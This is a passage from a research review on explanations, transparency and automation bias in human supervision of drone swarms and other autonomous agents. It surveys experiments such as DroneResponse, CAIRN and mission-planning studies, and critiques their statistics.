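These results seem to conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which people who saw explanations felt they understood more. But the students without explanations had to interpret moving icons on a map, while Winikoff's participants had already read that the battery was low. An explanation adds less when people already know the relevant facts. The machines in Winikoff's scenarios also behaved sensibly, so more trust in them was justified. The study can't show whether a contrastive explanation would help people overrule a drone that was making a mistake.

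### A faithful answer built on a false belief

A goal tree gives an exact account only if the program follows it. If programmers change the plans without updating the tree, the answers will describe the old program. A tree also can't explain decisions that other software makes. If a neural network chose the delivery drone's path around a building, the tree can show why the drone flew to the charging pad but not why it passed the building on the left.

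In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that a BDI agent make the high-level decisions while learned models do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. All the information also goes to a component that produces explanations. They give worked examples but no finished system or tests with users.

Even with this arrangement, the explanation may be factually wrong. Suppose another drone is on the charging pad, and the delivery drone's vision model mistakes the other drone's dark casing for part of the surface. The software records that the pad is free, and the delivery drone diverts to it. When the operator asks why, the answer includes "the pad is free". The program did act on that belief, so the answer would pass any test of fidelity.

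The operator also can't tell from the answer how reliable the belief is. If the software records the pad as free whenever the vision model's confidence exceeds 60%, an image scored at 62% produces the same answer as one scored at 99%.

In one of Luckcuck and colleagues' examples, a rover in a nuclear waste store changes its route because its sensors indicate an obstacle. The explanation identifies the sensors as the source of this information, and the researchers suggest adding an image for the operator to check. The delivery drone could likewise show its picture of the pad, with the time it was taken and the model's confidence. An operator might then spot the other drone, which the words "the pad is free" would not reveal.

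Formal verification of the agent's program has the same limit. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a tool that can check whether an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. Such a proof would still hold if a faulty position reading led the drone to lower the parcel at the wrong house.

Reports from other drones can expose some false beliefs. In Mualla and colleagues' 2021 design, the assistant program checks the drones' explanations for conflicts and can add facts that a drone didn't have. If another drone had reported landing on the pad, the assistant could warn the operator that the pad was occupied. But if it only corrected the explanation, the operator would no longer see the false belief that caused the diversion. The assistant should show the drone's original belief next to the correction, so that the operator knows where the drone is going and an engineer can later find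 out why.

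## Giving reasons with a proposed mission plan

When software proposes a plan for several vehicles and waits for approval, the operator can check its reasons while it is still easy to choose another plan. Because the operator has to respond, researchers can count how many good plans people accept and how many bad ones they reject. Winikoff's participants instead rated how much they trusted a machine that had already acted.

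Most of this research is about transparency, meaning how much the screen shows of the software's plans, reasons and expected results. Researchers call the planning software an agent. Many of them design their screens around the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to what an operator should know about an agent:

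- Level 1 is the plan, including the agent's goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning, such as the constraints, the risks and the trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 is the outlook, including the expected result, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) quotes messages from an interface that Stowers and colleagues built on this model. In one plan, the agent proposed using a drone called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther to search for a man. It explained that Hawk was the fastest drone and that both vehicles were good at searching in poor visibility. It predicted that Hawk would arrive first, but added that it was uncertain how long the search would take and that it had assumed a quick find. An operator who learns that the man is hiding can see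 from this assumption which part of the plan no longer holds.

Chen and colleagues don't think operators always need all three levels. They suggest that someone with little time may need only the proposed action and the likely result, although Bhaskara notes that researchers had not tested this.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on 24 missions. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice, and the participant picked one. Plan A was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants received four messages before each mission's objective, two of which were relevant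 to the choice.

Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the screen. The most basic version showed only the plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". Another added the agent's reasons, including the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, as text and as a wheel with wedges of different sizes and colours. The fullest version also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

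Bhaskara reports the average rates for the two fuller versions and their gains over the most basic one, which give the following results.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted Plan A when it was right** | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| **Rejected Plan A when it was wrong** | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every Plan A would have made the right choice on 62.5% of missions. When participants saw only the plan, they chose correctly about 68% of the time, so their judgement added little. They chose correctly about 80% of the time with the reasons, and about 86% with the uncertainties.

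Reasons can help people notice what an agent has left out. Suppose the commander wants a search to stay out of sight, and Plan A sends the fastest boat. The plan alone doesn't show whether the agent considered the commander's wish. If the agent's reasons are only speed, coverage and capabilities, the operator can see that it didn't.

The uncertainties mainly helped people reject bad plans. They raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points, while the 2-point rise in correct acceptances was not statistically significant.

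Psychologists often combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to agree:

$$d' = z(\text{share of good plans accepted}) - z(\text{share of bad plans accepted})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 90% of good plans and 90% of bad ones has a sensitivity of 0. The average rates in the table give a sensitivity of about 0.8 for the plan alone, 1.6 when reasons are added, and 2.1 when uncertainties are added as well.

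Response time and workload didn't differ between the three versions. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest version than with the plan alone, even though the agent was wrong equally often with both. Despite this higher trust, they also rejected more of its bad plans. Their trust in how the agent analysed and displayed information stayed the same, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because that information was always accurate.

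Because the reasons were accurate, the experiment doesn't test whether operators would notice a false one, such as a speed based on a faulty sensor.

The agent's high error rate also gave participants good reason to check each plan. A planner would need to be right far more often before anyone used it on real missions, and operators might then check its plans less. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew how reliable the advice was before each set of missions. More transparency helped them reject bad advice from a less reliable agent but not from a highly reliable one, possibly because they hadn't looked closely at the extra information when the agent was highly reliable.

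### Where later experiments disagree

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues compared three versions of their interface. All three gave the plan and the reasons, two added the expected results, and one of those also added the uncertainties. Participants accepted the most good plans with the version that showed everything, but they also found it the least usable. According to Bhaskara, the paper didn't report whether these differences were statistically significant.

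The same team published a fuller account, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020). *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists this study among the experiments in which transparency made decisions more accurate without slowing them or increasing workload.

The same article describes a 2021 study in which Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency increased automation bias. Participants rejected fewer bad recommendations and became worse at telling good advice from bad, the opposite of what happened in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

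Two other experiments on unmanned vehicles had intermediate results. Transparency raised participants' sensitivity, but more by leading them to accept good advice than by leading them to reject bad advice. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. If a new screen raises the acceptance of good plans to 95% and changes nothing else, sensitivity rises from 1.1 to 1.9, yet the operator still approves 40% of the bad plans. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of safety if a bad plan could cause a collision.

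Adding more information can also cancel the benefit of giving a reason. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when they saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The benefit disappeared when the screen also showed how old that information was. The researchers thought this had made the reason ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean the road is still blocked or has since cleared, and the screen didn't show which the agent had assumed.

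A single label for the agent's confidence may not help either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each choice. The agent's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants decided more accurately and quickly when they could see which conditions the agent had considered and how these would affect each vehicle. About half of them also saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the agent was somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so the label produced no overall gain.

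*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments. The results generally favour transparency when people respond to proposals or supervise an agent. Only two experiments found a higher workload. The findings on response time are conflicting, and people responded more slowly in one experiment on plans for several unmanned vehicles. Twelve experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents.

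*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. Both findings can be true if most of the advice in the experiments was good, because people who agree with it more often will then be right more often.

The format of the reasons may explain some of the conflicting results on speed. *Transparent Automated Advice* found that more transparency led to faster decisions and a lower workload, and attributes this to using icons and graphics where others had mostly used text. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose how much to see made decisions no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

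Designers could also leave out the recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* notes that earlier experiments paired extra information with a recommended choice, which may have encouraged automation bias. An operator who sees how fog affects each vehicle, but sees no recommended plan, has to compare the options.

### A recommendation from fuzzy rules

Researchers prepared the agents' reasons for these experiments, but a working planner has to generate its own. In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to do this for swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another). Their planner would use fuzzy rules to assign tasks, and it would turn the rules behind each recommendation into a sentence for the operator. Experts in drone missions would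 help write the rules. One example rule postpones a task when its risk is high and its priority is low.

Suppose a swarm is searching a flooded town, and one drone's next task is to photograph a warehouse roof in a strong wind. The planner gives the task a risk score of 74 out of 100. With some invented settings, it would reach a recommendation as follows:

1. It turns the scores into words. Risk starts to count as high at 50 and is fully high at 90, so a score of 74 is high to degree 0.6 and moderate to degree 0.4. The task's priority is low to degree 0.75.
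2. It works out the strength of each rule. The rule for postponing has a strength of 0.6, the smaller of its two degrees. Another rule, "if the risk is moderate, then continue", has a strength of 0.4.
3. It combines the conclusions. If postponing counts as 1 and continuing as 0, the weighted average is 0.6.
4. It turns this number into advice. Because 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, the screen shows "Postpone the warehouse, because the risk is high and the priority is low".

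An operator who knows that people have climbed onto the warehouse roof can see that the priority is wrong and reject the recommendation. The sentence comes from a rule the planner used but leaves out the rule for continuing, which was two-thirds as strong.

### When learning changes what "high risk" means

The DLR design would also improve with experience. After simulated or real missions, reinforcement learning could adjust the boundaries of words such as "high" or the weight of a rule, but not a rule's structure or logic.

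Suppose the swarm has been postponing too many tasks, and learning raises the boundaries of "high" by 5 points, to 55 and 95. The same score of 74 is now high to degree 0.475 and moderate to degree 0.525. The weighted average falls from 0.6 to 0.475, so the planner recommends continuing because the risk is moderate, even though neither the wind nor the wording of any rule has changed.

Both explanations describe the calculation accurately. But an operator who has learned that the planner postpones low-priority tasks in this wind will now predict its advice incorrectly. They may also read "moderate" as a sign that the wind has dropped. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips similarly changed the meaning of "safe" when they repaired their StarCraft II controller, but they did it by hand. A learning planner could change what its words mean after every set of missions.

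A change in a rule's weight is harder to see. Suppose learning also multiplies the postponing rule's strength by 1.2, to 0.57. The weighted average rises to 0.52, and the planner again recommends postponing "because the risk is high". By the planner's definitions, "moderate" now fits the score slightly better than "high". The recommendation depends on the extra weight, which is missing from the stated reason.

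Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could make the system less intuitive, even though the rules keep their structure. They propose limiting how far learning can move each setting and making changes gradually, with human oversight. They also want learning to reward consistent rules and coherent language, not only fast missions, but they don't give a formula for consistency or coherence.

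Limits would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a shift of only 5 points reversed the advice about the warehouse. Gradual changes make it easier for engineers to catch a mistake, but an operator may not notice that the meaning of a word has slowly changed. Designers could keep the settings fixed during a mission and show the score beside the word, as in "high risk (74, high starts at 55)". Before the next mission, they could show operators a few familiar situations in which the advice has changed.

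No operators have tested the planner, because the 2025 paper describes a proposed design. Özcan and colleagues plan to simulate search-and-rescue missions and compare the planner with reinforcement learning that has no fuzzy rules. The participants would be drone operators with different levels of experience. The researchers expect the planner to improve operators' situational awareness and decisions and to increase their trust.

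A test could show whether any extra trust was justified only if the planner sometimes gave bad advice, as Mercado and colleagues' agent did. The same operators would also need to return after the planner had learned new settings, to test whether they understood what "high risk" now meant.

### Air traffic controllers judge two agents

Experts can judge an agent's plan by the standards of their profession as well as by the reasons on the screen. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from sessions in which air traffic controllers commented aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. The agents issue clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading, and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.

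| | Hawk | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| **How it decides** | Rules, one clearance at a time | Finds the best combination of plans for several aircraft |
| **Aircraft it marks as relevant** | Any that might come too close to the selected aircraft | Any that affect the selected aircraft's plan, and any that affect theirs |
| **What controllers saw** | Relevant aircraft and a list of clearances | The same, plus the full plan for each of these aircraft |

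(This Hawk has no connection with the drone in Stowers and colleagues' experiment.)

The controllers found Hawk easier to understand, although the screen didn't show its rules. They had to infer its reasons from the aircraft it marked and the clearances it gave. Falcon showed its plan for every relevant aircraft. The controllers considered this a benefit, but one described the result as "a lot to interpret". An operator could have the same difficulty with a plan for a whole swarm, because each drone's route may depend on several others.

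The display helped the controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take five minutes to gain one nautical mile. They could therefore tell that Hawk was too cautious, and why. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers thought could have gone back to its own navigation. They could see what Hawk was doing but couldn't understand why.

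Some controllers trusted the agents less as they saw more of them. One described becoming increasingly negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may still not trust a transparent and safe agent if its work falls short of their standards. If the controllers were right about the faults, their lower trust was well calibrated, and a screen that reassured them would have made it less so.

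Procter and colleagues recorded opinions about clearances that had no known correct answer, so their study didn't test whether those opinions were right. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment chose between two plans with a known correct answer, which let the researchers count mistakes. Professional standards help experts recognise poor work, but can also lead them to reject a good plan because no person would have made it, much as Search's test pilots discarded good surprises along with bad ones.

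## Explaining several search drones at once: DroneResponse

An operator approving a mission plan can read the reasons for it before the mission starts. But when several drones are searching, they make decisions in flight, sometimes two at the same moment, and often act before the operator has read why. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied how to explain these decisions in DroneResponse, a University of Notre Dame system in which drones help emergency crews search for people. They showed viewers recordings of four drones flying at once.

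### The rules and the first design

Each drone runs a state-transition model. The drone is always in one state, such as searching or tracking, and rules determine when it moves to another. The study covered four kinds of event.

| Event | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| **Mist, rain or snow** | Flies lower and slower, so that its software can still detect people |
| **A person detected with enough confidence** | Switches from searching to tracking and follows the person |
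| **Low battery or lost signal** | Returns to its launch point, unless an override sends it to the nearest landing pad |
| **A no-fly zone on the route** | Takes the shortest route around it, or asks for help if it can't find one |

(The route planning was a mock-up, because the team had not finished building it.)

Image-recognition models determine whether some of the conditions are met, so a drone will also start tracking if its model misclassifies a ball as a person. The explanation would then be faithful to the software but contain a false claim, as with the delivery drone and its charging pad.

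In the first design, a label beside the drone's icon on the map showed the event. A separate box in the drone's colour showed the action, the reason and operational details such as the new speed and height. Both appeared automatically, and the operator could acknowledge, suspend or reconfigure the behaviour.

The researchers tried this design on 26 senior undergraduates from a course on drone software. The students watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. When several events occurred at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. (No whole number of people out of 26 comes to 83%, so the figure probably leaves some students out.)

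The researchers then made four changes:

- The explanation box now includes the video frames behind the decision, so the operator can check it without looking elsewhere.
- The full box appears only when the drone's confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise, the drone's panel at the side of the screen just gets a coloured border.
- The label on the map gives the event and the action together, such as mist and flying lower and slower.
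- When the operator has to take over to prevent a crash, the words "Needs Manual control" and a picture of a controller blink.

### Five recorded missions

The main study used five videos of about 90 seconds each. The researchers recruited crowd workers with no drone expertise through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each worker one video. They analysed responses from 78 of these workers. Seven people with one to five years of drone experience watched all five videos in random order. Each video froze after a drone had given an explanation, and the viewers then described the situation in writing and answered questions about it.

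The table gives the crowd workers' results. The second column is the average share of mission questions they answered correctly. The third comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure.

| Video | Mission state perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| **1. A drone tracks an object that it has mistaken for a person** | 23% | 66.0 |
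| **2. A drone correctly reports mist** | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| **3. One drone wrongly reports mist and another finds a person (short explanations)** | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| **4. One drone wrongly reports mist and another finds a person (detailed explanations)** | 32% | 84.5 |
| **5. One drone needs manual control and another changes its route** | 49% | 74.0 |

Everyone who watched the second video knew what the drone was doing and why. When two events happened at once, 64% of crowd workers understood both with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Most people followed at least one event. For example, 88% fully understood the person detection in the third video, and 87% noticed the mist report in the fourth.

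The crowd workers most often complained that things happened too fast. The experts also felt short of time, and one wrote, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone". Still, six of the seven experts understood both drones' actions in the third video.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations should contain only what the operator needs for an immediate decision. They suggested a limit of four pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. The viewers reported these details after the video had stopped, but an operator can look at a label again during a flight.

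The median workload score was 86.0 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, so leaving out the details did not make the task feel easier. The fifth video also had two events, but its median was close to that of the second video, which had one. The researchers attribute this to viewers not having to look back and forth between the map and the video streams to check what was happening. If they are right, designers might reduce workload more by putting the evidence beside the explanation than by shortening the text.

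### How uncertain the 16-point gap is

With 78 people and five videos, the average group had 15.6 members. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang don't give the size of each group, but two of their percentages for the first video, 87.5% and 81%, fit 14 and 13 people out of 16. The 48% reported for the fourth video doesn't fit a group of 16, in which seven people would be 44% and eight would be 50%. The smallest group that could produce 48% has 21 members, so either this group was larger than average or the figure isn't based on a simple count of people.

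The uncertainty in the gap depends on its standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, 0.64 and 0.48, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. With 16 people in each group, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from short explanations being 18 points worse to 50 points better. With 25 people in each group, it would still run from 11 points worse to 43 points better. The researchers would have needed about 150 people per video to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points.

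The paper also reports that only 25% of the fourth video's viewers recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. If so, at most 25% can have understood both drones' actions. The 48% figure therefore presumably uses a looser standard, which further weakens the comparison.

The researchers also excluded more than a quarter of the 109 responses, mostly for being vague or irrelevant. A viewer who had lost track of the mission might well write a vague answer, so the exclusions probably made comprehension look better than it was. They may also have raised one video's result more than the other's.

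Short explanations may still be the better choice when two drones act at once. Transparency generally helped in the mission-planning experiments, but people in them had only one decision to make at a time. Still, this study alone offers little support for short explanations beyond the viewers' complaints about speed and the students' trouble with the first design.

### Whether the explanations caused the errors

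Crowd workers perceived 23% of the mission state correctly when a single drone was wrong and 62.5% when a single drone was right. Five of the seven experts also believed the false detection of a person in the first video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

The study can't establish this, because nobody watched the same missions without explanations. Even without a label, a viewer who saw a drone start to circle something might have assumed that it had found a person.

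The object may have been hard to make out. Crowd workers made 15 comments about difficulty recognising things in the video streams, ten of them about the first video. About 81% of that video's viewers said they had looked at the drone's video stream or had wanted to. Some of them seem to have looked for evidence that the drone was wrong and found the picture unclear, which would not be automation bias.

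The scoring also favours the video in which the drone was right. In the second video, a viewer who believes every label would answer correctly about the weather, speed and height, because the label includes the mist and the drone's lower, slower flight. In the first video, the same viewer would get the main event wrong and have no such help with speed and height. The scores would therefore differ somewhat even if the explanations had no effect on how much people trusted the drone.

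The experts' result is more direct because it concerns a specific false belief. But with only seven experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would accept the detection is 29% to 96%. The experts also came from the researchers' personal networks.

A better experiment would show four versions of the same footage, with the drone's decision either right or wrong and either explained or unexplained. If explanations cause automation bias, people should accept more of the wrong decisions when they are explained. The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues included a group without explanations, and rule-based explanations seemed to persuade people in that study, so the DroneResponse researchers' conclusion is plausible.

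The viewers also weren't in command of the drones. They couldn't move a camera, query a drone or take over, and they weren't responsible for a missing person. Real operators have more training and more reason to check, but they may have to watch for hours before anything happens, while each viewer knew that something was likely to happen within 90 seconds. Operators might therefore catch more mistakes than the viewers did, or fewer.

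*Human-Drone Collaborations in Human-on-the-Loop Emergency Response Systems* (Agrawal, 2022) describes the guidelines from this work as initial. The dissertation also examines how people intervene in five kinds of emergency, including river rescues and defibrillator deliveries, and uses the patterns to model when a human can override a drone.

### Full explanations only for uncertain decisions

Hiding the full explanation when a drone's confidence is high saves a lot of reading. The rule works well if the drone makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low.

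Suppose the drones report 200 sightings of a person during a long search. They report 180 with high confidence, 9 of which are wrong, and 20 with lower confidence, 10 of which are wrong. The operator sees full boxes for only the 20 lower-confidence sightings instead of all 200, and these boxes cover 10 of the 19 false sightings. The other nine look exactly like the 171 correct sightings made with high confidence. Operators may also learn that a missing box means high confidence, and check those sightings even less.

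The third video contains a mistake of this kind. One drone wrongly reported mist with high confidence, so viewers got no detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experts noticed the error. The fourth video did show the details. Five experts found the person but were unsure about the other event, so the extra text doesn't seem to have solved the problem either.

Designers could also give full explanations for a random sample of confident decisions. If they sampled one in ten, the operator in the example would see 18 more boxes and probably only one more false sighting. The sample would mainly serve as a running check on whether the drones' high confidence was justified.

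In their final guidelines, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by the consequences of an action as well as by its uncertainty. The explanation for a drone that starts tracking a possible victim would then be more detailed than the one for a drone that descends because of mist. When confidence is low, they want the explanation to prompt the operator to check the video, which they expect to work better than just showing a confidence score. They had not yet tested these proposals.

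Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a second score for DroneResponse, called reliability. The confidence score estimates the probability that the software has classified an object correctly. The reliability score accounts for noise in the image and differences between the current scene and the training images. A model trained on summer hillsides might report a person in deep snow with 95% confidence but low reliability, so the drone would ask the operator to confirm or reject the sighting.

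This would catch some confident mistakes, but it wouldn't catch a drone mistaking a person-shaped rock for a person on a clear summer day. It also requires the operator to be free. If nobody answers within a set time, the software records the failure and the drone decides on its own. So while an operator is busy with one doubtful sighting, another drone may act on a sighting that its own software has flagged as unreliable.

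The 2022 design limits the number of alerts too. Essential alerts always appear. The others have priorities from 1 to 5 and appear only if they don't push the total above a maximum. One of its example explanations includes the detail that a drone "reduced altitude by 8 m", although the 2021 study recommended leaving out operational details.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, treat confident detections in almost the opposite way. In their simulated search with six drones, a highly confident drone stops and waits for the operator to check the sighting. A less confident drone looks at the object again and sends a temporary alert that the operator can ignore. If its confidence doesn't rise, it dismisses the sighting. The researchers require human approval because image-recognition software that does well on standard tests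 can still mistake rocks and tree limbs for people outdoors.

This gives the operator a chance to catch a confident mistake before the drone acts on it, but every confident sighting takes up the operator's time. In a preliminary test, operators felt pressed to answer the drones' many alerts and often missed messages from a program that advised them what to do next. The researchers moved both kinds of message into one list and gave each kind its own colour.

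Unlike the DroneResponse viewers, Barr and colleagues' participants controlled the drones, in 20-minute missions. They performed significantly better with the program's advice, which ranked up to three useful actions, than without it. An operator can use the advice to decide which sighting to check first, but still has to judge whether the sighting is real.

Letting operators choose the confidence threshold may not help much, since Barr and colleagues' participants could change their drones' thresholds but rarely did so without advice. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes another adjustable threshold, whose alerts grow stronger in steps. An indicator turns yellow as a score approaches the threshold, then turns red with a chime when the score crosses it. If the score stays there for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts flashing. DroneResponse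 could use similar steps instead of choosing between a full box and a coloured border. However, if the steps depended on uncertainty alone, a confident mistake would still produce the weakest signal.

### Asking when a clue would change the plan

In more recent work from Notre Dame, a drone's freedom to act depends partly on whether its decision fits the current search. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) describe the system, CAIRN, in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*. CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as searching trails or waterways, and uses a large language model to interpret clues.

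Suppose that a region search has a probability of 65% and a waterways search 12%, as in one of the paper's examples. A drone then finds a red hat in a lake, and the missing girl was wearing one. Because the hat scores high for relevance and for confidence in its meaning, the system multiplies the waterways probability by 1.8 and rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%. Waterways rises to about 20%, and the region search falls to 59%. The region search still dominates, so the drones need the operator's permission to switch.

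The software would ask the operator this question even though it was confident about the hat, so the operator would have a chance to notice if it had mistaken a red buoy for one. When the system asks, it shows images, locations, the proposed plan, its reasons and an estimate of the cost. At other times, operators can open the reasons for any decision. When no strategy is clearly best, the drones can switch between the top ones but must notify the operator.

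A high-confidence mistake gets less attention if it supports the current strategy. If the software mistook a scrap of red cloth near the girl's last known position for her hat, the drones could continue the region search without asking a human. A separate check limits the harm from such mistakes by letting a drone inspect a clue on its own only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

The reasons may also be wrong, because the language model writes them. In one example, the researchers asked the model twice whether a blue and black bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one. It produced one yes and one no, each with a plausible reason. An operator who saw only the first answer would have to compare it with the picture to find the error.

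The reasons also take time to produce. Each step that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds in the simulation, so the five reasoning steps would take two and a half to four minutes. That may be acceptable for redirecting a search, but an operator whose drone is descending towards a power line needs a much faster explanation.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with seven types of lost person and 20 clues. They report that it interpreted the clues correctly and adapted the search appropriately. In the one mission they describe in detail, an operator confirmed a change of strategy. The researchers were still working with search-and-rescue experts to find out whether the system's requests for input match what operators need to know.

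### When the fleet grows

An operator with more drones has less attention for each explanation. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *FleetScape* with six professional pilots who supervised simulated building inspections. The pilots wore a headset that displayed the drones over a three-dimensional model of the site, and the researchers used the same freeze-and-question method as in the DroneResponse study. Pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more drones, their workload rose and they mostly reacted to alerts.

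FleetScape shows details for the drone the pilot selects and simplifies the others. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission. One of the DroneResponse students had suggested a similar feature that would enlarge a drone's camera view whenever an event occurred.

Touch cues may convey some of the information that would otherwise go on the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), they improved awareness compared with visual cues alone, without increasing workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and someone who confidently accepts a false sighting might rate theirs highly. Touch cues also help only when the software raises an alert. An operator with 15 drones who mostly reacts to alerts is unlikely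 to inspect a sighting that a drone has marked as certain.

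## Dashboard and conversational explanations of drone intrusion alerts

Viewers of the DroneResponse videos complained that things happened too fast to check. Someone who reviews alerts after a flight can spend several minutes on each one, and should catch most of the drone's mistakes if time pressure were the main reason people accept them.

Intrusion alerts warn that someone may have attacked a drone's radio network, for example by flooding it with traffic (denial of service), sending false signals (spoofing), or recording genuine messages and sending them again later (replay). *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people each audited the same 20 alerts. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning but weren't necessarily drone operators. The detection system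 was right on 14 of the alerts. The researchers included some mistakes the system had made with high confidence, so that nobody could do well just by accepting confident verdicts.

One group saw only the system's decision. A second had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a language model that ran the same explanation tools and put the results into words.

The tools provided feature attributions, counterfactuals, graphs of how one reading affects the probability of an attack, and a way to change a reading and see the new verdict, but no if-then rules. For a denial-of-service alert, an attribution might show that the packet rate mattered most.

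### Measuring appropriate reliance

When a person and a system give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. Researchers therefore often ask for one decision before the advice and another after it, then look at the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use these cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice:

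$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{wrong first decisions followed by correct advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were right resist wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first decisions kept}}{\text{correct first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose an auditor's first decision differs from the system's verdict on eight of the 20 alerts. The system is right about five of these, and the auditor switches to its verdict on three, for a RAIR of 0.6. The auditor is right about the other three but keeps the original decision on only one, for an RSR of 0.33.

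Someone who always adopts the system's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so researchers need both measures.

Neither measure counts mistakes that the person and the system share. In the example, the system is wrong about six alerts, and the auditor initially agrees with it on three of them. Those three mistakes affect accuracy but not RAIR or RSR.

### Results that match an earlier study

Nguyen and colleagues report these averages:

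| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the system** | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| **Switching to correct advice (RAIR)** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **Resisting wrong advice (RSR)** | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Someone who agreed with every alert would have an accuracy of 0.70. On these figures, people with a dashboard or a language model were barely more accurate, and they abandoned most of their initially correct decisions when the system was wrong.

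However, the test value for resistance looks too large. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and compares the groups' average ranks:

$$H = (N-1)\,\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar r_g-\bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, $r_i$ one person's rank, $\bar r_g$ a group's average rank and $\bar r$ the overall average. The paper reports an $H$ of 38.26. It doesn't give the ranks, but a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, for 57 people in three equal groups, gives about 10.

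A value of 10 would still be statistically significant. The reported value may be higher because the researchers treated each decision as a separate observation, even though one person's 20 decisions aren't independent. The paper doesn't state which unit they analysed.

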